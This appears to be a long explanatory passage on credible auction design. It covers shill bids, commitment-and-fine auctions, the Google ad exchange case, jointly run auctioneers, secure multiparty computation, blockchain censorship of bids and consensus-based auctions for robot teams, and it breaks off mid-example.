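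A shill bid is one that the seller places while posing as an ordinary bidder. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills. It calls an auction shill-proof if a profit-seeking seller has no reason to place shill bids. Credibility is a different property. A shill has to bid under the same rules as everyone else, but Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer can also lie to one bidder about what another did.

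An auction can be shill-proof without being credible. One example is an ascending auction that stops after enough rounds and asks the remaining bidders for sealed second-price bids. A shill bid in the last round might win the item and leave the seller with nothing, and it is unprofitable on average. But an auctioneer that reads the final bids can still overstate the second-highest one.

Komo and colleagues call an auction weakly shill-proof if shilling does not pay on average, and strongly shill-proof if it does not pay even for a seller who knows every bidder's value. An ascending auction with the best reserve is only weakly shill-proof, because a seller who knew that B would go up to 7 could safely use shill bids to push the price to just below 7. In a Dutch auction, any shill bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the item. The Dutch auction is the only optimal auction with publicly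 visible bids that is strongly shill-proof. The strong test may be the relevant one for AI agents that bid in the same market every day, because the auctioneer can learn a lot about their values from past auctions.

Shill-proofness can also conflict with efficiency. A truthful auction that always gives the item to the bidder who values it most cannot be even weakly shill-proof, at least if its rules use no information about the distribution of bidders' values beyond the best reserve price. Without a reserve, the seller in an ascending auction has a reason to bid the price up to the reserve it would have chosen.

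### Sealed commitments and fines

Ascending and Dutch auctions can take many rounds, which makes them impractical when a decision has to come within milliseconds. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma with two rounds and some cryptography. Their deferred-revelation auction uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A bidder combines its bid with a random number to produce a code that reveals nothing about the bid, and it cannot later open the code to show a different one. For a single item and bidders with the same distribution of values, the auction goes as follows:

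1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to its bid. In later versions it also pays a deposit to cover any fine, possibly held on a shared ledger.
2. The auctioneer forwards every commitment to every bidder.
3. Each bidder opens its commitment by sending its bid and random number. The auctioneer passes these on, and everyone can check them against the codes.
4. The highest opened bid wins, at a price equal to the second-highest or the reserve, whichever is greater.
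5. Anyone who made a commitment but did not open it pays a fine to the winner.

The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but it must choose their bids before it sees the real ones. It can, however, commit to several invented bids and open only the useful ones. In the two-slot example, it might commit to invented bids of 6, 8 and 9, see the real bids of 10, 7 and 4, and open only the 6. This would bring in 4 more than running the auction honestly but incur two fines, so the auctioneer would be worse off if each fine were above 2.

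Ferreira and Weinberg show the effect of the fine with one real bidder whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest auctioneer with a reserve of 1 earns 1. Without fines, a dishonest auctioneer can commit to an invented bid of 2, reveal it when the real bid is 2 and hide it when the real bid is 1. If ties go to the real bidder, the dishonest auctioneer earns 1.5 on average. A fine of 1 for hiding the bid cancels out the real bidder's payment of 1, and the average falls back to 1.

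The fine needed to deter hiding depends on how likely very high values are. If values have a known maximum, a fine above it always works. A much smaller fine, equal to the reserve price, is enough if the virtual value rises at least as fast as the value. This holds for uniform and exponential distributions, regardless of the number of bidders.

For distributions with heavier tails, the virtual value may rise more slowly, at a rate of at least $\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With several bidders, cheating may then still pay a little. A large enough fine guarantees that honesty earns at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of what the best cheating strategy would, for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. With $n$ bidders and a reserve price $r$, Ferreira and Weinberg prove that the following fine is sufficient:

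$$r\left(\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}(1-\alpha)^{-1/\alpha}$$

For three bidders, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this fine is 1,440 times the reserve price. A smaller fine might work, but fines anywhere near this size would put off honest bidders. An agent that crashed between the two rounds would owe the same fine as a cheat.

When bidders' values have the heaviest tails, no fine is large enough to deter cheating. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is at least $x$ with probability $1/x$, for every $x$ from 1 upwards. Any fixed price earns 1 on average, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. For any fine $L$, the auctioneer can commit to ten invented bids of $100L$, $10{,}000L$ and so on, each a hundred times the last. If the real bid is below $100L$, the auctioneer opens all the invented bids and sells nothing. Otherwise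 it opens the invented bids that are no higher than the real one and hides the rest. Each invented bid acts like a separate reserve price and adds about 0.99 to expected revenue. The auctioneer pays fines only when the real bid is at least $100L$, which happens with probability $1/(100L)$, so ten fines cost it at most 0.1 on average. It therefore expects to earn at least 9.8, compared with 1 if it is honest, and more invented bids would earn even more.

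This profit comes from extremely rare, enormous payments that agents with fixed budgets could not make. For most computing markets, the practical difficulty is therefore the size of the fine.

### Markets for shared computing services

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets where agents buy shares of servers and networks. These markets limit what each agent can use and what groups of agents can use together. In one example, two agents can each use up to 2 units of a server but only 3 between them. The first values each unit at 10 and the second at 5, so the first gets 2 units and the second gets 1. The first agent pays 5, the value of the unit that the second goes without. If the operator pretends that the second agent bid 6, the first pays 6 and cannot detect the lie. Checking every agent's identity would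 not prevent this fraud, because it needs no invented bidder.

Lovén and colleagues also measured what an operator could gain on two simulated networks, with 68 and 135 agents. When capacity was scarce, altering a real bid raised revenue by 0.003% to 0.02% of welfare, and inventing a bidder raised it by about 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither manipulation reduced welfare. The invented bid of 6 in the two-slot auction took 4 out of 17, or about 24%. The gains were probably smaller in the simulations because dozens of rival bids leave little room between the price and what the winners would pay.

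One remedy is an ascending auction in which agents broadcast their decisions directly to one another, with a verified list of participants and proof of the available capacity. The deferred-revelation auction is another option when each agent wants one unit and capacity comes in whole units, but it does not work for every kind of shared capacity.

A simpler remedy is for agents to pay the machines' owners directly and for the operator to earn a fixed fee for each unit delivered. The operator then gains nothing by inflating prices, provided that it owns none of the machines and has no ties to the bidders. Even a small percentage commission restores the incentive to inflate prices, and many online marketplaces charge one. The remedy also does not stop a supplier from raising prices by offering less capacity than it has.

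An operator willing to give up some revenue can also post a fixed price and serve agents in a fixed order. This mechanism is truthful and credible and needs only one round, but it can be inefficient. At a price of 5, only A and B would buy slots. At a price of 3, C would want one too and might get it ahead of A.

### Do sellers cheat when they can?

In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2023) tested this with human participants at the University of East Anglia. Two buyers, each with a random value between 0 and 100 tokens, bid for an item, and a seller kept the payment. The groups changed at random in each of ten rounds, so sellers could not build a reputation. In one version, a computer enforced the second-price rule. In another, the rule was the same, but the seller saw both bids and could choose either buyer as the winner and charge any price up to that buyer's bid.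 A third version was an ordinary first-price auction.

Of the 48 sellers who set their own prices, 23 overcharged in every round, 22 sometimes did and 3 never did. On average, the sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids, and only six took all of it every time. They chose the higher bidder in 99% of rounds, so they cheated almost entirely on price.

Buyers partly anticipated this. In theory, they should expect a dishonest seller to charge the full bid, and so bid as they would in a first-price auction. They bid about 101% of their values when the computer enforced the rule, 83% when the seller set the price and 74% in the first-price auction. Average revenue was 36, 53 and 50 tokens respectively. The buyer with the higher value won at least 80% of the time in every version, with no significant differences over the ten rounds.

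Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers disliked breaking rules, so they ran the game again with 72 new participants and left the second-price rule out of the instructions. Sellers then took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers' bids fell to 75% of their values. A stated rule therefore restrained people even when nobody could catch them breaking it. Participants earned about £19 each, so it is unclear how far this result applies to larger stakes. It is also unclear how far it applies to software, since a program that sets prices to maximise revenue would not be restrained in this way unless its designers built the restraint in.

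### Google's advertising exchange

Online advertising has already faced these problems. Exchanges auction ad space on a web page while the page loads, which leaves no time for an ascending auction. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 trade newsletter that accused some second-price auctioneers of raising their minimum prices after seeing the bids. According to Ferreira and Weinberg, demand for transparency led major exchanges to switch to first-price auctions.

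Google runs AdX, an ad exchange, and DFP, software that publishers use to sell advertising space. The US Department of Justice and several states sued Google in 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it was an illegal monopolist in advertising technology (Macpherson, 2026, *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*). The ruling covered two markets (Holt, 2026, *Google won't be forced to sell its ad exchange following antitrust ruling*).

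*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the court also found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX and DFP together and had used dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors and manipulate auctions in its own favour. One policy, First Look, gave AdX a chance to buy space before rival exchanges. Last Look let AdX see the best rival offer before bidding. Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

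None of these three policies involves an invented bid. Last Look is closer to Vickrey's worry about a late bid from someone who has read the others. It also didn't have to be secret to work, so it falls outside Akbarpour and Li's definition, which covers only whether the auctioneer will follow its announced rules, not whether it wrote them to favour itself.

The government argued that Google could keep abusing its position unless it sold AdX and DFP. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema declined to order a sale. She instead told Google to change how its system works, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reports that Google also does not have to publish DFP's auction code, and that the order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. The court published its reasoning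 later in September.

Publishing the code would have let outsiders check the auction's rules, but not whether the bids were genuine. A sale would have gone further by separating the exchange from the software that decides which exchange wins. The European Commission believes that only selling part of the business would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). Under the American order, Google keeps both the exchange and the software, so the order's effect depends heavily on whether anyone can detect a breach of the new rules.

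## Sharing the auctioneer's job among several operators

Bidders have less to fear from a dishonest auctioneer if no single organisation can add a bid or change a price. This requires independent operators, because a company that owned all the machines running the auction could still do either. Suppose five companies jointly run the auction for the two slots, in which A, B and C bid 10, 7 and 4. The companies do not trust one another, and each might profit from a different result, so they need a procedure that each will follow out of self-interest.

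### One result from five auctioneers

Khan, Vilaça and colleagues (2016), in *A Distributed Auctioneer for Resource Allocation in Decentralized Systems*, designed such a procedure for community networks, whose members build and own the equipment that connects them. Only some members own a gateway to the wider Internet, and the others bid for bandwidth on it. Any of the gateway owners, or providers, could profit from running the auction alone, so they act as the auctioneer together. With the five companies as providers, the auction would go as follows:

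1. Each agent sends its bid to all five providers. A provider that gets no valid bid from an agent records a neutral bid, which leaves that agent out.
2. The providers agree on one list of bids. If B sent 7 to everyone, the list must show 7. If B sent different bids to different providers, they settle on one.
3. Each provider sends its copy of the list to the others. If two copies differ, the auction ends without a result.
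4. The providers split the calculation into tasks, give each task to several providers and compare the answers. A mismatch again ends the auction.
5. The allocation and prices take effect only if all five providers report the same ones.

Some auction algorithms need random numbers, which a provider might choose to suit itself. To prevent this, each provider commits to a number between 0 and 1. The providers then reveal their numbers, add them up and keep the part after the decimal point. No provider can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the others'.

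The procedure has to withstand groups of cheats as well as single ones. Khan and colleagues use a standard called a k-resilient equilibrium. Let $P$ be the agreed procedure, and let $K$ be any coalition of at most $k$ providers. The procedure is k-resilient if, for every joint plan $P'$ that the coalition might follow instead,

$$u_i(P'_K, P_{-K}) \le u_i(P) \quad \text{for every } i \in K$$

Here $u_i$ is provider $i$'s expected gain (the payments it receives minus what the bandwidth is worth to it), and $P_{-K}$ means that everyone outside the coalition follows the procedure. The condition must hold even if the coalition knows in advance the order in which messages will arrive. With $k = 1$, it rules out only the gains a provider could make by cheating alone.

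The version that Khan and colleagues built needs more than $2k$ providers to withstand coalitions of $k$, so five providers can withstand coalitions of two. Each task goes to at least $k+1$ providers, here three, so at least one of them is outside any coalition of two and will report the right answer. The coalition therefore cannot get a false price accepted and can only cause a mismatch, in which case nobody gets paid.

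### Running times on a community network

Khan and colleagues tested the procedure on Guifi.net, a community network that connects more than 28,000 locations. They ran up to eight providers on four computers in Barcelona and Taradell, and averaged the times over 100 rounds.

One test used a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers bid. The calculation is little more than sorting, so sharing it among providers saves no time, and the messages between them add a delay. Even so, an auction with eight providers and 1,000 users produced a result in under a second.

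The other test used an approximate form of VCG, with up to 125 users who each needed all their bandwidth from one provider. The largest auctions took about 400 seconds on a single machine and about 100 seconds when split among the eight providers. The providers were faster because each user's payment is a separate calculation, so four pairs of providers could work on different users at once. But pairs protect only against a provider cheating alone. To withstand coalitions of three, the providers would have to work in two groups of four, which could handle fewer users at once.

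The algorithm's running time grows with roughly the ninth power of the number of users, so a fourfold speedup would let it handle only about 17% more users in the same time. The tests timed only providers that followed the procedure, so the proof is the only evidence that providers do not gain by cheating.

### A veto for every provider

Cheating is pointless in this design because any disagreement ends the auction, but the same rule lets any provider stop the auction by lying or just staying silent. If eight providers are each up 99% of the time and fail independently, all eight are up together only 92.3% of the time. The auction would be unavailable for about 677 hours a year, compared with 88 for a single machine. Replicas that work by majority would carry on without the missing provider. The providers here cannot safely do so, because the model assumes that every message arrives eventually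 but sets no limit on how long it takes, so they can never be sure whether a provider has stopped or is just slow.

The proof assumes that every provider prefers some result to none. This is reasonable for sellers who get paid only if the auction succeeds, but a provider might be able to sell its bandwidth for more elsewhere. If a failed auction is always run again, a provider that dislikes a price of 4 can stop the auction and hope for better bids next time. A competitor of A's could also bribe a provider to keep A off the cluster. The calculation of $u_i$ leaves out bribes and second attempts.

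Khan and colleagues also assume that when an agent sends different bids to different providers, those bids are random, but an attacker can choose them. The providers agree on each bid one binary digit at a time, so they can settle on a bid that the agent never sent. For example, if B sends 7 (0111 in binary) to some providers and 8 (1000) to others, they might settle on 15 (1111).

Someone outside the procedure also has to enforce the result by handing over the bandwidth and collecting the money. If one company controls access to the cluster, it can ignore an allocation that all five providers agree on.

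Joint operation also does not prevent the shill bid of 6. Every provider can read the bids as they come in, so a provider could have a friend send 6 to all five before the deadline. The five lists would match, so every cross-check would succeed, and A and B would each pay 6 instead of 4. Preventing this would require hiding the bids from the operators.

### Giving the calculations to the bidders

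The bidders can also do the auctioneer's calculations, although they have an even more direct interest in the prices. Parkes and Shneidman call a division of the work faithful if no agent can gain by misreporting its value, altering a message or miscalculating, as long as the other agents do none of these things. This must hold even if the agent knows the others' values. Faithfulness is a weaker guarantee than ordinary VCG gives, because with a trusted auctioneer an honest bid is best whatever the other agents do.

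Their main method is to keep each agent away from the number that sets its own price. In the two-slot auction, the agents could divide up the four problems behind the VCG prices as follows:

| Problem | Correct answer | Agents that may work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Best total with everyone | 17 | A, B and C |
| Best total without A | 11 | B and C |
| Best total without B | 14 | A and C |
| Best total without C | 17 | A and B |

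B can safely work on the first problem. Its gain is the total value of the chosen allocation minus 14, and it can no longer change the 14, so it gains most when the group finds the best allocation.

Each agent must also send its bid directly to the centre. If A's bid passed through B, B could change it from 10 to 12 for the first problem only. B pays 14 minus what the others get in the chosen allocation, so this would lower its price from 4 to 2.

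The agents can then post any improvements they find on a shared board. The centre accepts a new answer only if it beats the current one, so B cannot undo progress towards the 14. Work on that problem ends when everyone except B agrees that it is solved.

Another method gives each problem to two agents. If their answers differ, the centre does the calculation itself and punishes the agent that got it wrong. The centre can then safely give an agent the problem that sets its own price, provided its partner is honest. But if A and B both report B's price as 10 instead of 14, B saves 4 and can share the money with A. Parkes and Shneidman consider only agents that cheat alone. Khan and colleagues guard against such collusion by giving each task to more providers than the largest coalition they want to withstand.

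The centre can also ask the agents only about their own values, rather than giving them calculations to do. In an ascending auction, the centre asks each agent whether it still wants a slot at the current price. An agent that has dropped out cannot return, so all its answers have to fit a single value. Lying is then equivalent to submitting a false bid, which VCG prices already make unprofitable.

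All three methods still need the centre, whereas M-DPOP, the protocol by Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, needs only a bank to collect the payments. Parkes and Shneidman also acknowledge that their assumptions are in tension, because distributing the work makes sense only if computation is a burden, yet their agents compute willingly whenever they have nothing to lose by it. C wins no slot and pays nothing, so if the work were any burden to it, it would do better to leave the calculations to A.

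### Computing with bids that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from private numbers without any of them seeing those numbers. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe what they believe was the technique's first large-scale practical use, an auction among Danish sugar-beet farmers in January 2008.

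Several thousand farmers had contracts to supply beet to Danisco, Denmark's only beet processor. When the EU cut its support for beet production, the contracts needed to move to the farms that could grow beet most profitably. An auction could do this, but nobody was suitable to run it. Bids reveal a farm's productivity and financial position, and the farmers feared that Danisco would use this knowledge when it renegotiated their contracts. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and some of them secured debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive. So Danisco, the growers' association and the research project behind the system shared the auctioneer's role.

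The system split each number in a bid into three shares, one for each party. Suppose B bids 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. B's computer picks a random number, say 30, and uses the line $7 + 30x$. It sends the parties the line's values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 37, 67 and 97. One share reveals nothing about the bid, because every possible bid has some line through that point. Any two shares determine the line and so reveal the bid.

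The parties can add numbers without revealing them. If A's computer uses the line $10 + 50x$, its shares are 60, 9 and 59. Each party adds its share of A's bid to its share of B's, which gives 97, 76 and 55. These values lie on the line $17 + 80x$, so by pooling them the parties learn that the bids total 17 but not that they are 10 and 7.

Each farmer's bid listed how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices. The parties added up the shares to get total supply and demand at every price, still in hidden form. To find the price at which supply equalled demand, they compared the two at the middle price, discarded half the range and repeated. This took about 12 comparisons, because halving 4,000 prices 12 times leaves about one. The parties could safely see the result of each comparison, since anyone who knew the final price could work out those results.

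Comparing hidden numbers takes many more messages than adding them, so Bogetoft and colleagues designed a faster way to compare them. The number of comparisons in their auction depends only on the number of possible prices, but in a second-price auction it grows with the number of bidders, so a second-price auction with many bidders could be much slower.

The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred the rights to produce about 25,000 tons of beet. Of the farmers who answered a survey after bidding, 78% agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential. Danisco and the growers' association were satisfied with the system and used it again.

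The farmers still had to trust the three organisations to some extent. Any two of them could have pooled their shares and read every bid. The system also assumed that all three would follow the protocol, so it had no defence against a party that deliberately used false shares to change the price. Bogetoft and colleagues describe a version that protects against dishonest bidders, but they judged the risk too small to justify the extra computation. Any of the three could also have delayed the result, because each had to insert a USB stick and enter a password to start the calculation.

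They also considered a sealed hardware device that would receive all the bids and reveal only the result. Somebody would have to install, update and back up the device. It would also hold every bid in readable form, so an attacker would need to break into only one machine to read them all.

### What a blockchain guarantees

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, adding new entries in batches called blocks. An auction can run on a blockchain as a smart contract, a program that all these computers execute in the same way. Anyone can then check that the contract applied the rules correctly to the recorded bids, and no single company can stop the auction or change a recorded bid.

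The auction is vulnerable when bids are being added to the record. On Ethereum, a block can appear every 12 seconds, and a single computer, the proposer, makes the final decision about what goes in each block. Suppose the auction accepts bids in only one block, and C's owner runs the proposer for that block. The owner leaves out A's bid and includes B's and C's. With two bids for two slots, the contract correctly awards each bidder a slot at a price of zero, and welfare falls from 17 to 11.

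Blockchains generally guarantee only that a valid transaction gets onto the chain eventually, which may be after the auction closes. *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (Fox, Pai and Resnick, 2023) therefore measures how much an attacker would have to pay to keep a transaction out for a given time. The proposer collects the tip a user attaches to a transaction only if it includes that transaction, so an attacker has to pay the proposer at least $t$ to keep a bid with a tip of $t$ out of one block.

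In their simplest example, two bidders compete for one item in a second-price auction, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The honest bidder submits a sealed bid with a visible tip. The other bidder sees the tip and may bribe the proposer to leave the bid out. It does so whenever its own value is at least $t$, because it then wins the item for nothing but the bribe. The honest bidder, with value $v$, therefore wins with probability $t$ and gains $v - t$ when it does. Its expected gain is

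$$t\,(v - t)$$

which is largest at $t = v/2$. The briber wins three-quarters of the time. The seller earns nothing, compared with 1/3 in an honest auction, and the proposer earns 1/4 on average from tips and bribes. Welfare falls only from 2/3 to 5/8, so most of the harm is to the seller.

Sealing the bids does not help, because an attacker can infer them from the tips. A tip of 0.3, for example, implies a value of 0.6. Adding bidders does not help either. Each honest tip raises the cost of excluding all the rival bids, but the bidder pays the whole tip while everyone shares the benefit. As the number of bidders grows, each tips so much less that their combined tips shrink, and the briber almost always wins.

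One of the two remedies Fox and colleagues consider is to keep the auction open for several blocks, so that the attacker has to bribe several proposers. This works only if there are more blocks than bidders, so an auction with 100 bidders would have to last more than 20 minutes.

The other remedy is to have several proposers at once. The bidder offers a large tip if only one of them includes the bid and a small tip if several do. Suppose there are five proposers, the large tip is 1 and the small tip is 0.01. Each proposer wants to include the bid in case the others leave it out, so all five do and the bidder pays 0.05. To keep the bid out, an attacker would have to offer each proposer 1, for a total of 5. This depends on the proposers being independent, because a company that controlled all five could include the bid only once and collect the large tip every time.

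### Hiding bids and forcing them in

Proposers and others can also exploit pending transactions that they do not exclude. Duschang's *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* describes a currency exchange where a user's order waited in the public queue for ten seconds. A bot placed a larger order of the same kind ahead of it, which worsened the user's price, and then reversed its own trade at a profit. In an auction, someone who can read the pending bids can outbid the highest one whenever the item is worth more than that bid, and otherwise decline to bid.

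The deferred-revelation auction's sealed commitments and fines would keep rivals from reading bids early, but would not stop a proposer from leaving bids out. In *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains*, Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2026) propose a design that addresses both problems and does not charge losing bidders the fee for recording a transaction.

Each bidder first pays a deposit that covers any number of auctions. To bid, it sends a committee a commitment to its bid and a cryptographic proof that it has paid a deposit. The proof does not reveal whose deposit it is. The committee members sign the time the commitment arrives, and the official time is the median of their timestamps, so a dishonest minority cannot make a late bid look early. The bidder then reveals its bid to a second committee, whose members list the valid bids they receive. The other computers on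 the network reject any block that omits the highest listed bid. Only the winning bid goes into the record. The deposit stays locked until the bidder reveals its bid or shows that it was lower than the winning one.

Alpos and colleagues report that one of the two proofs a bidder needs takes 13 milliseconds to produce and the other takes 47 to 159. These figures exclude the time messages take to travel between bidders and committees. The design needs an honest majority on the first committee, at least one honest member on the second, a network that hides who sent each message, and a known limit on message delays. Honest bidders have to bid slightly before the deadline to allow for these delays, while an attacker can exploit differences between clocks to bid slightly after it.

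### Who fills the blocks

Ethereum's proposers usually sell the right to choose a block's transactions to specialised companies called builders, which compete for it in a separate auction. Anyone who wants to keep a bid out of a block can therefore buy that right, or pay the builder that buys it.

A few builders win almost all of these auctions. In Duschang's figures from 2026, Titan had 47.6% of blocks and BuilderNet had 26.0%. An undated snapshot of Rated's live dashboard, *PBS Landscape*, shows 50.6% for Titan, 29.9% for BuilderNet and 15.5% for Quasar. The snapshot covers only about 7,050 blocks, or roughly one day, so the exact shares may not be typical.

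To keep a bid out of a one-minute auction, builders would have to exclude it from all five blocks. If each block's builder were drawn independently in proportion to these shares, Titan could do this alone about 3% of the time, and the three largest builders could do it together about 81% of the time.

Valuable transactions are even more concentrated than blocks. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, estimate that Titan takes 80–85% of builders' surplus, the money left in a block after the builder has paid the proposer. Builders later refund some of this surplus to their customers, so it is not all profit. Four of the seven users that pay the most in fees appear to send their transactions only to Titan, which can then offer proposers more than its rivals. The research comes from Greenfield, an investor in Titan's parent company, but it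 uses public blockchain data that others can check.

BuilderNet, an attempt to share the work among operators who also share the transactions they receive, seems to have helped the largest builder, Titan. Beaverbuild, which like Titan had about 40% of the market, closed its own builder in 2025 and joined BuilderNet, but many of its main customers moved to Titan instead. Rosenmayr and Samadi suggest that BuilderNet may be slower, and that its operators cannot add their own optimisations or special services for customers.

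None of these figures shows that builders are excluding bids. More direct evidence comes from Binance's blockchain, where only approved builders can compete. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that these builders routinely drop valid low-fee transactions when including them would reduce profits. An AI agent bidding on cheap computing time might have its bid dropped for the same reason, without anyone targeting it.

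*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes making it more expensive to exclude transactions on Ethereum. If a builder kept leaving out transactions it should have included, the network would reject its block and the builder would lose the entire reward. The paper estimates that this would make sustained censorship about ten times as costly as earlier proposals would, assuming all participants act to maximise their profits.

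Ethereum's developers also plan to build the sale of blocks into the protocol. According to *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026), this upgrade was due to reach the Hoodi test network on 26 October 2026. The upgrade alone would not end Titan's exclusive deals with its customers, which are private and made outside the protocol.

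## Auctions that cooperating agents run among themselves

Agents that share a goal do not need the deposits, fines and committees that protect bidders from one another. They have no reason to bid falsely, so nobody has to pay, and the auctioneer only has to compare the bids and make sure everyone knows the result. Robots can do this themselves, which helps when they cannot reach a central machine, for example underwater or in a collapsed building.

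### The contract net

Around 1980, the computer scientist Reid Smith designed the contract net for computers that solve problems together. Any agent that needs help with a task can announce it and act as the auctioneer for that task alone. Suppose robot 1 finds a crate blocking an aisle but has no arm to lift it:

1. Robot 1 announces the task and the equipment it requires.
2. Each robot that hears the announcement works out how well it could do the job. Robot 2 is 40 metres away and robot 3 is 15 metres away. Robot 4 has no arm either, so it ignores the message.
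3. Robots 2 and 3 reply with their distances, which serve as bids.
4. Robot 1 awards the task to robot 3 and waits for a report that the aisle is clear.

Robot 3 can hold its own auction to pass on part of the job, perhaps to a robot with a broom. The same agent can therefore be the auctioneer for one task and a bidder for another.

Robot 1 is still a single point of failure, but only for one crate. If it crashes before awarding the task, every other auction continues, and the next robot to find the crate can announce the task again. If robot 3 breaks down on the way, robot 1 never gets its report and can offer the task again after a timeout.

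*Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024) uses such auctions to assign tasks within a team of robots with different abilities. A person can give the team a task by opening an auction, as a robot would. The design allows for noisy sensors but assumes that the robots are honest.

The temporary auctioneer can choose only among robots that receive its announcement, and the best one for the task may be out of range. Simultaneous auctions cause another problem. If robots 1 and 5 announce tasks at the same moment, robot 3 may bid for both and win both, or bid for one and leave the other to a robot much farther away. Some tasks need several robots with different skills or have to happen in a set order, as Aziz, Pal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, and a simple auction with one winner per task can't handle either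 requirement.

### Agreeing on the highest bid

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, did away with the temporary auctioneer as well. In their consensus-based auction algorithm, each robot takes at most one task and keeps a table that lists, for every task, the highest bid it knows of and the robot that made it. The robots then repeat these steps:

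1. A robot without a task looks for tasks that it values at more than the highest bid in its table. It picks the one it values most and enters its own bid and name.
2. It sends its table to its neighbours, meaning the robots it can reach directly.
3. For each task, it compares its own entry with its neighbours' and keeps the highest bid and that bidder's name. A fixed rule breaks ties, for example in favour of the robot with the lower number.
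4. If another robot's name has replaced its own, it gives up the task and goes back to step 1.

The auction ends when the tables stop changing. Nobody announces a result, because every robot can read it from its own table.

The shape of the network determines how long this takes. Suppose five robots stand in a line, each can reach only the robots next to it, and robot 5 makes the highest bid for a task. Robot 4 learns of the bid after one round of messages, robot 3 after two, and robot 1 after four. In general, let $y_i(t)$ be the highest bid for the task that robot $i$ knows of after $t$ rounds, and let $N_i$ be its neighbours. Then

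$$y_i(t+1) = \max_{k \in N_i \cup \{i\}} y_k(t)$$

After $t$ rounds, each robot knows the highest bid made by any robot up to $t$ links away. All the robots are therefore sure to know the winning bid only after $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter, the number of links on the shortest path between the two robots farthest apart. The diameter is 4 for the line of five robots and 1 if they are all directly linked to one another. At ten rounds a second, a line of 100 robots would need almost ten seconds, and in the meantime robot 1 might have set off for a task it had already lost.

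With several tasks, a robot that loses one bids for another, which can push a third robot out of its task. These changes must end because no bid can beat the highest bid overall, so that award is final once every robot has heard of it, after at most $D$ rounds. The highest remaining bid then cannot be beaten either, and every robot hears of it within another $D$ rounds. With $m$ tasks, the robots therefore agree within about $mD$ rounds, and their allocation is the same as that of a central auctioneer that repeatedly accepts the highest remaining bid.

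### Bundles of tasks

The same paper extends the method to robots that can each take several tasks. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that most increases its total value, and it bids that increase. The robots build their bundles without communicating, so the bundles often overlap. They then exchange tables, settle the conflicts and start building again.

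Suppose robot 1 has to photograph sites after a flood. A picture of the bridge is worth 10. The dam would add 6, because robot 1 would reach it after the bridge, and a radio tower would add 3. Robot 1 bids these values, but robot 2 then bids 12 for the bridge and robot 3 bids 7 for the dam. Because robot 1 has lost the bridge, it releases the bridge and every task it added afterwards. It can now go straight to the dam, which raises the dam's value to 8, so it outbids robot 3. If robot 1 had dropped only the bridge and kept its bid of 6 for the dam, the dam would have gone to robot 3, which values it less.

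Releasing tasks makes the tables harder to compare, because the highest bid may no longer be valid. If robot 2 later loses an earlier task and gives up the bridge, its bid of 12 could stay in the other robots' tables and prevent anyone else from taking the bridge. Each robot therefore records how recent its information about every other robot is. Newer information from robot 2 replaces older information, even if it lowers the bid. After comparing an entry with a neighbour's, a robot adopts the neighbour's version, keeps its own or erases the entry. It erases the entry if, for example, each robot's table lists the other as the winner, because neither is claiming the task and they have to bid for it again.

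The robots have to agree only on the bids, so they can have different information about the world. If robot 1's map is off by two metres, its bids will be slightly wrong, but the robots can still agree on who won. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), which applies the bundle algorithm to satellites, also notes that the algorithm works when agents have different information.

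Tasks that appear or change during a mission are harder to allocate, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026). If the robots add a new task to the end of their existing bundles, they may miss a better combination, but if they start again, they must repeat every round of messages. The paper describes a variant that divides a swarm into geographical clusters, so the robots solve several small problems instead of a large one.

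### Why greedy bidding gets at least half

Choi and colleagues prove that both algorithms achieve at least a certain share of the best possible welfare. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) gives this share as 50%.

An example with two agents and two tasks comes close to the limit. Each agent can do only one task. Agent 1 values the tasks at 10 and 9, and agent 2 values them at 9 and 0.

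| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 0 |

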